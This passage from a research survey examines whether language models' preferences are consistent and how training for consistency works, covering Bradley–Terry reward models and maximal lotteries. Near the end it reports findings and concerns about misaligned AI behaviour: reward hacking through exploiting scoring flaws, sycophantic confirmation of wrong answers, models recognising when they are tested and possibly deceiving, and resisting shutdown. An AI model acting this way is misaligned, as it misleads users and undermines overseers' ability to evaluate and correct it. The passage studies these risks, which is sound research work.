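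Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model a description of what a traveller or tenant wanted and asked it about flights, flats or hotel rooms in two ways. The model estimated the most the user would pay for each option, and it also estimated how much one option's price would have to change to make two offers equally good. Suppose room A costs $150 and room B $200, and a model estimates that the user would pay at most $180 for A and $260 for B. The user then gains $30 from A and $60 from B, so B's price could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. If the model, when asked directly, answers that B would have to be $10 cheaper, it has contradicted its own valuations and reversed its recommendation from B to A.

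The researchers asked each of 300 such questions 15 times and searched for the dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers. No set of values fitted any model's answers within the margin of error. The next table compares the direct answers with the separate valuations over 48 pairs of offers. The last column shows the remaining error for hotels after the best fit, as a share of the price.

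| Model | Significant disagreement | Clear reversal of preference | Hotel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% | 45% |

The remaining errors were much smaller for flights and flats, at 2–6% of the price. GPT-5.5's dollar figures usually disagreed, but they clearly reversed its preference for only one pair of offers. Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements despite having the largest hotel errors, probably because its answers varied more from call to call, which made real disagreements harder to detect. Counting significant failures can therefore make an erratic model look more consistent than it is.

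This standard is much stricter than transitivity because it requires the amounts to agree as well as the order. Most of these failures would matter for a system that negotiates prices, but not for one that only ranks offers.

### Why forced choices cannot test completeness

None of these studies establishes whether language models have complete preferences, because a model that must answer A or B will always appear to have compared them. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness. They measure how far a model's answers are from an even split across both orders of the options, and find that larger models are more decisive. But an agent that is indifferent between two options has complete preferences and may still split its choices evenly. A model that settles every hard comparison by choosing the shorter description would be perfectly decisive without comparing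 the options described.

Refusals would be more informative. *Multiple latent orderings* notes that language models often decline to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. Its statistical model treats this as a coin toss that happens with probability α:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where θ is an option's score and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This may predict the answers well, but it gives the same treatment to a model that finds two options equally good and one that can't compare them.

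Tak and colleagues let models answer "Indifferent" and counted it as a failure of completeness if a model replied that the options were incomparable or if its choice changed when the options swapped places. A reply of "incomparable" is evidence of a gap in the model's preferences, but a changed choice may only show sensitivity to layout, so the combined score doesn't measure how often models have gaps. Even the stated answers are hard to interpret. When one of the Qwen3 models had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI has no preferences, settled on "Indifferent", and then answered with the $30.

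Gaps in a model's preferences could also explain some of the reversals on the ladders. Suppose a model prefers a better generator to a worse one but can't compare either with a new law on data privacy. If it is forced to choose, it may pick the worse generator over the law and the law over the better generator. These choices and its preference for the better generator form a strict cycle, even though the comparisons it can really make are transitive.

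Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals in personal freedom and religion and the fewest in life and species, which would fit this explanation. However, only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom. A proper test would let the model say that it can't compare two options, and then check whether it still says so after two noticeable improvements to one of them.

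### Whether violations indicate faults

Inconsistency is most clearly a warning sign in forecasts. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of no rain, at least one answer is wrong, because the true chances add up to 100%. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Paleka and colleagues checked logically related forecasts, including negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities. They measured how much a forecaster was guaranteed to gain by removing the contradictions. Even models with extended reasoning had substantial violations, and more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

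Consistency checks on forecasts are useful because they can be run before the outcome is known. But they link consistency to accuracy about facts. The closest equivalent for preferences is a model choosing for someone who has a definite ranking of the options. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one of those choices is wrong for that person, whatever their ranking is. If the person can't rank the options, the cycle doesn't show that any of the choices is wrong.

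The factual questions in *Multiple latent orderings* show that consistency can be a poor guide to how much a model knows. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had several rankings of American cities by size. Denver, which is actually the 19th largest, was near the top of two rankings and 41st out of 50 in the most common one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall, so the inconsistency pointed to a specific gap in the model's knowledge. On half-lives, three models each had a single consistent ranking. The researchers suggest that models with partial knowledge may switch between several rankings, while models with almost none settle on one uninformative ranking. If so, a developer who looked only for contradictions would miss the models that knew least.

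General ability also predicts the ladder scores poorly. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini had more curves that never fell than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 Standard did with reasoning. If the scores mainly reflected competence, we would expect the larger model to do better. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, but these were cycles among varied outcomes, which a model can mostly avoid by getting the easy comparisons right.

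Sensitivity to wording is easier to judge than intransitivity, because putting a dollar sign in front of a prize or swapping the order of two options gives nobody a reason to change their choice. If a model's choice changes anyway, a developer can treat that as a fault without settling whether preferences must be transitive. A cycle that persists in every wording and both orders is more likely to come from how the model compares the options, and the tester then has to ask whether it conflicts with anything the user wants.

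For matters of taste, a natural benchmark for a model's consistency is that of the person it acts for. Ford and colleagues propose asking people the same questions, as people are also known to give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. If a traveller's own valuations of hotel rooms were off by 20%, an assistant whose valuations were off by 19% would be at least as consistent as the traveller, though it might still recommend the wrong room.

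## Training systems to be consistent

A developer who can measure how far a model's choices are from fitting a ranking can also train the model to reduce that distance. Andrews proposes that a program generate choice problems, such as shopping budgets at different prices, that the model answer them, and that a formula turn the answers into a penalty. The penalty is zero exactly when some objective, such as a utility function, could have produced all the answers. The developer can report the penalty as a test result or add it to the quantity that the model minimises in training.

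### How the penalties work

The simplest version concerns probabilities. In the earlier example, the model forecasts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Suppose it will buy or sell tickets at those prices, where each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. A bettor can sell the model half a ticket on each event for 0.35 and 0.25, collect 0.60, and pay out 0.50 whether or not it rains. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of one ticket, which is 0.10 here. Bruno de Finetti proved that no such profit exists if and only if some probability distribution matches all the model's forecasts.

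For preferences, the model divides a budget among several goods at many prices, and the penalty is one minus Afriat's efficiency index. The shopper whose index was 0.91 would have a penalty of 0.09. In a third version, the model divides money among assets that pay out in different circumstances. The penalty is zero if and only if one set of beliefs and one utility function for money, with no preference for risk, explain every choice. Andrews knows of no study that has run this third test on a language model.

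None of these penalties needs labels. The program that writes the problems already has the prices and the logical relations between the events, so nobody has to say which basket was right or wait to see whether it rained. Questions are therefore easy to produce, and a second model could search for problems that the first handles badly. The program can also word the same problem in several ways and penalize a model whose answer changes with the wording.

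Many checks test only part of what consistency requires. A model trained only to avoid direct contradictions between two purchases could still have contradictions that run through three or more. GARP rules those out too, and by Afriat's theorem, a set of purchases that satisfies GARP needs no further consistency checks. The developer also doesn't have to choose a utility function in advance. But the model's next purchase might still contradict earlier ones, and many different utility functions may fit the purchases so far.

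Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or a grocery shopper, and testing consistency only within that role. A model that plays a vegetarian in one conversation and a butcher in another should buy different food, so contradictions between the two shopping lists are not a fault in the model. The developer has to fix the roles beforehand, because anyone who can invent a new role after seeing a contradiction can explain away every contradiction.

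A penalty of zero is also easy to reach in useless ways, since a model that always splits its budget evenly never contradicts itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue for training language models on many kinds of consistency, therefore want developers to keep the usual training objective as well. One of their formulas is

total score = usual score + λ · consistency score,

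where λ sets how much consistency counts. If λ is too small, the model can ignore the second term, and if it is too large, the even split becomes attractive. The efficiency index has a further weakness as a training signal. It depends only on the worst cycle, so a model with one bad cycle and a model with a hundred equally bad ones pay the same penalty.

### What training has achieved

Andrews's paper reports no training runs. The nearest experiment changes the training data instead of adding a penalty. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, further on 50,000 simulated consumers. A program generated each consumer's purchases one at a time, drawing baskets at random and keeping only those that left the whole history consistent with GARP.

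They then tested the model on 154 real people who had each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and had it predict the rest. Its average error fell by 31% on the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. The data from imaginary consistent consumers improved these predictions even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. But predictions over ten choices got worse for 33 people.

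It is unclear how much of the gain comes from consistency. The imaginary consumers also spent exactly their budget every time, and some of the gain may come from learning that rule, which isn't built into a general forecasting model. Aguiar and Kashaev could separate the two effects by comparing their model with one trained on imaginary consumers who spend exactly their budget but violate GARP. They compare it only with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses. They also measure how well the model predicts other people's choices, not whether a system that makes its own choices would become more consistent.

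In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to judge other models' answers, using verdicts from a larger judge, Qwen2.5-Max. Those verdicts were highly intransitive. For each question, the researchers found the groups of answers linked by cycles of preference, ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, and discarded the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

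When the small model was trained on all the data, 64.3% of the answers it judged fell into intransitive groups. Training it on the filtered data reduced this to 50.5%, while removing a random fifth of the data had no comparable effect. But filtering raised the model's agreement with human judges only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Other methods train a model to agree with itself across repeated samples, wordings or formats. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports significant improvements in agreement across 26 languages. This kind of consistency is different from transitivity, but experiments with it show how training for consistency can affect a model's other behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave in four ways and then applied seven consistency methods, in a total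 of 602 runs. The last column of the table gives the average change under one method, which makes the model's internal activity the same with and without a misleading cue.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it | Change in its rate under one method (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −55.2 |
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.2 |
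| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. A model that agrees with the user however a question is worded is already consistent, so the training doesn't correct it, whereas tricks for exploiting a scoring system vary from case to case and tend to drop out. However, in their control experiment, training a model on its own most likely answers, without selecting for consistency, also reduced the exploitation of scoring flaws, by 7.1 points, and barely changed agreement with wrong answers. Some of the benefit therefore came from retraining on the model's own output, while the harm seems to come from selecting for consistency.

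The harm also depended on whether the model had already been trained to follow instructions. Consistency training barely changed how often the Llama models that Meta had trained this way confirmed wrong answers (−0.2 points), but it raised the rate by 19.8 points in the versions without instruction training.

### When people's comparisons form a cycle

So far the inconsistency has been in the model. It can also be in the data. To learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, developers commonly fit a *Bradley–Terry model*. This gives each answer a score r and assumes that

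P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and an answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Fitting uses empirical risk minimisation, selecting the scores with the lowest average loss. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to the actual winner. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

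Giving each answer a score rules out cycles in advance, and the formula also constrains how often one answer beats another. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply, so A must beat C about 78% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this assumption is strictly stronger than the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

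*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example that no set of scores can fit. One person ranks three answers C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Suppose all three people compare every pair. For a pair in which the winner leads by d, the average loss is

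(2/3) · log(1 + e^−d) + (1/3) · log(1 + e^d).

For each pair alone, the best fit is d = 0.69, which gives the favourite its two-thirds chance. But the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.69. The best compromise makes all three zero. The fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if people had found the answers equally good. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that matched the observed majorities. More data wouldn't help, because nothing in the hypothesis class can represent a cycle.

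In practice, people rarely compare every pair equally often. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The language model then learns to give answer A, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A. A has the top score only because the developer asked people to compare A with B more often than the other pairs.

Scores can go wrong even without a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank blue above red and red above green, and two people rank red above green and green above blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But if every pair comes up equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the colours by total wins, and red has seven to blue's six. Without green, blue would win. The scores form a complete,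 transitive ranking each time, yet the procedure violates alpha because it selects red from all three colours but not from red and blue alone.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that if people's rankings vary at random in a fairly general way, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

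A cycle among bad answers would do little harm, because the model should avoid them all. More relevantly, Liu and colleagues show that the probability that some answer beats every other also goes to zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three people, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make such a winner about ten times less likely. These results assume that no ranking or answer keeps a dominant share of the probability as n grows, so they fit a request for a poem better than a request for the capital of France.

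### Returning a lottery instead of a winner

If the majority goes round in a circle, a model can choose among the answers at random, with probabilities that reflect the comparisons. For two answers x and y, let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities p for which

Σ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every answer y,

where the sum runs over all the answers x. No single answer then beats the lottery on average. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always returns it.

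In the earlier example of the model that compared flats, A beat B by a margin of 0.4, B beat C by 0.2 and C beat A by 0.1. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery returns A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. Against B, for example, the lottery gains 2/7 × 0.4 from returning A and loses the same amount, 4/7 × 0.2, from returning C.

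| Comparisons | Highest score | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A | three-way tie | one third each |
| The same, but people compare A with B twice as often | A | one third each |
| The three flats | A | A 29%, B 14%, C 57% |
| The five people and three colours | red | blue |

The lottery keeps the information that the scores discard, and it doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair. The choice of method also greatly affects the result for the flats. The earlier "rationality layer", which repaired cycles by reversing the narrowest majority, put C last, but the lottery returns C most often.

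To train a language model this way, a developer replaces the scores with a network that predicts which of any two answers people would prefer. The language model and a copy of it then compete to give the answer people would prefer. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced this method, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it approximates a maximal lottery. In controlled experiments, it followed majority preferences more closely than standard training did and was less affected by irrelevant options.

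Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. They learn a separate lottery for each kind of prompt and correct for comparisons that nobody made. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) extends the idea to judges who rate answers on several criteria and whose preferences may be cyclic on any of them.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that the lottery "records the unresolved disagreement" in a cycle. It does so only in a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to each of the others, the lottery returns that answer every time, whatever the other 49% prefer. The lottery also gives up internal consistency. In the symmetric example, it may return B from A, B and C but never from A and B alone, which violates alpha. In exchange, according to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, it is the only rule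 of its kind that satisfies probabilistic versions of the main conditions in Arrow's theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found no study that had tested models trained in these ways against GARP.

Filtering out cycles, as Yu and colleagues do, suits cases where a single careless judge produced them, since a lottery would preserve the judge's mistakes. A lottery is better when the cycle comes from people who want different things, because filtering would create an agreement that doesn't exist. A developer can't tell which has happened from the verdicts alone, and so needs to record who made each comparison and ask some people the same question twice.

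### Consistent systems with bad aims

A model can have a penalty of zero whatever objective its choices fit, so Andrews proposes the penalties only as an addition to other training signals.

A more serious worry is that consistency could make bad aims more effective. If a travel assistant favours one hotel chain in 60% of wordings, training it to follow its own majority answer will make it favour the chain every time. If the figure were 40%, the same training would remove the bias. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model's descriptions of itself to match what it does, has the same ambiguity. If a model's stated rule prohibits a request but the model complies, training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule.

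Pres and colleagues also suggest that a model under pressure to behave consistently everywhere may learn to represent what kind of system it is, because this is efficient, and could use this to recognise when somebody is testing it. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour faithfully would be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. That depends on the descriptions being honest, and they acknowledge that people who judge explanations are easily persuaded by plausible ones. Africa and Mani didn't test deception, but they expect it to be one of the stable behaviours, which consistency training tends to strengthen.

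Ajayi and colleagues give the best positive argument for training consistency anyway. They argue that to trust another agent, we need its values to be reasonable and consistent enough that its choice in one situation is evidence about its choice in another. Without that consistency, good behaviour in a thousand tests is little evidence about the next case. Consistency also makes bad agents easier to detect, since a model that always favours one hotel chain is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally.

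This supports predictability, but a system can be predictable without a complete and transitive ranking. For example, an assistant is predictable if it always says it can't compare two treatments and asks the doctor. Trust also requires stability across roles, which tests within a single role can't establish. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their tests as a reward in training, but a model could then get full reward by ignoring every improvement to an option, which would make its curves flat.

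Coherence also does not make a system do what its user wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred the priorities behind language models' choices in four areas of medical diagnosis (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*). Many models were fairly coherent but had significant trouble describing their own priorities accurately or adopting the ones a user gave them.

### Whether these are the right axioms

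A developer who trains on a penalty must first choose the axioms, which Andrews treats as a limitation. The strictest of the three penalties would apply to a model that prefers known risks to unknown ones, though this may be sensible caution. It would also apply to a model that values money more in some circumstances than in others, as a person might if they expected to need it after an illness. There are weaker tests that allow for each of these preferences.

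However, all the alternatives Andrews discusses still assume a complete ranking. The budget test, like other forced choices, counts every purchase as a preference. Training on it would eventually penalize a model that couldn't compare two baskets and picked either one, and the model could avoid the penalty by inventing an exchange rate between its user's aims. Such training would also conflict with the aim of Thornley and colleagues, who want gaps in an agent's preferences so that it won't resist shutdown. A developer could leave choices between options the model can't compare out of the tests, but would have to know in advance which gaps are worth keeping.

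Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach, and Andrews cites them as disputing that rational choice theory is a suitable foundation for the behaviour of language models. They argue that a utility function leaves out much of what people mean by their values, some of which can't be traded off against each other. They also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They would align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and have the people affected agree on those standards.

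Andrews's advice to test within a role partly does this, but it uses the role only to decide which answers to compare. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the role determines what counts as a good answer. This difference matters when a role has rules of its own. Suppose an assistant keeps the last appointment of the day free for emergencies and otherwise books the latest one available. It will choose four o'clock when five is also open, but three o'clock when four is the last appointment. These choices violate alpha, and penalising them would train the assistant to abandon a good rule. As with Sen's dinner guest, the developer could remove the violation by describing the options more fully, but only after deciding that the rule is a good one.
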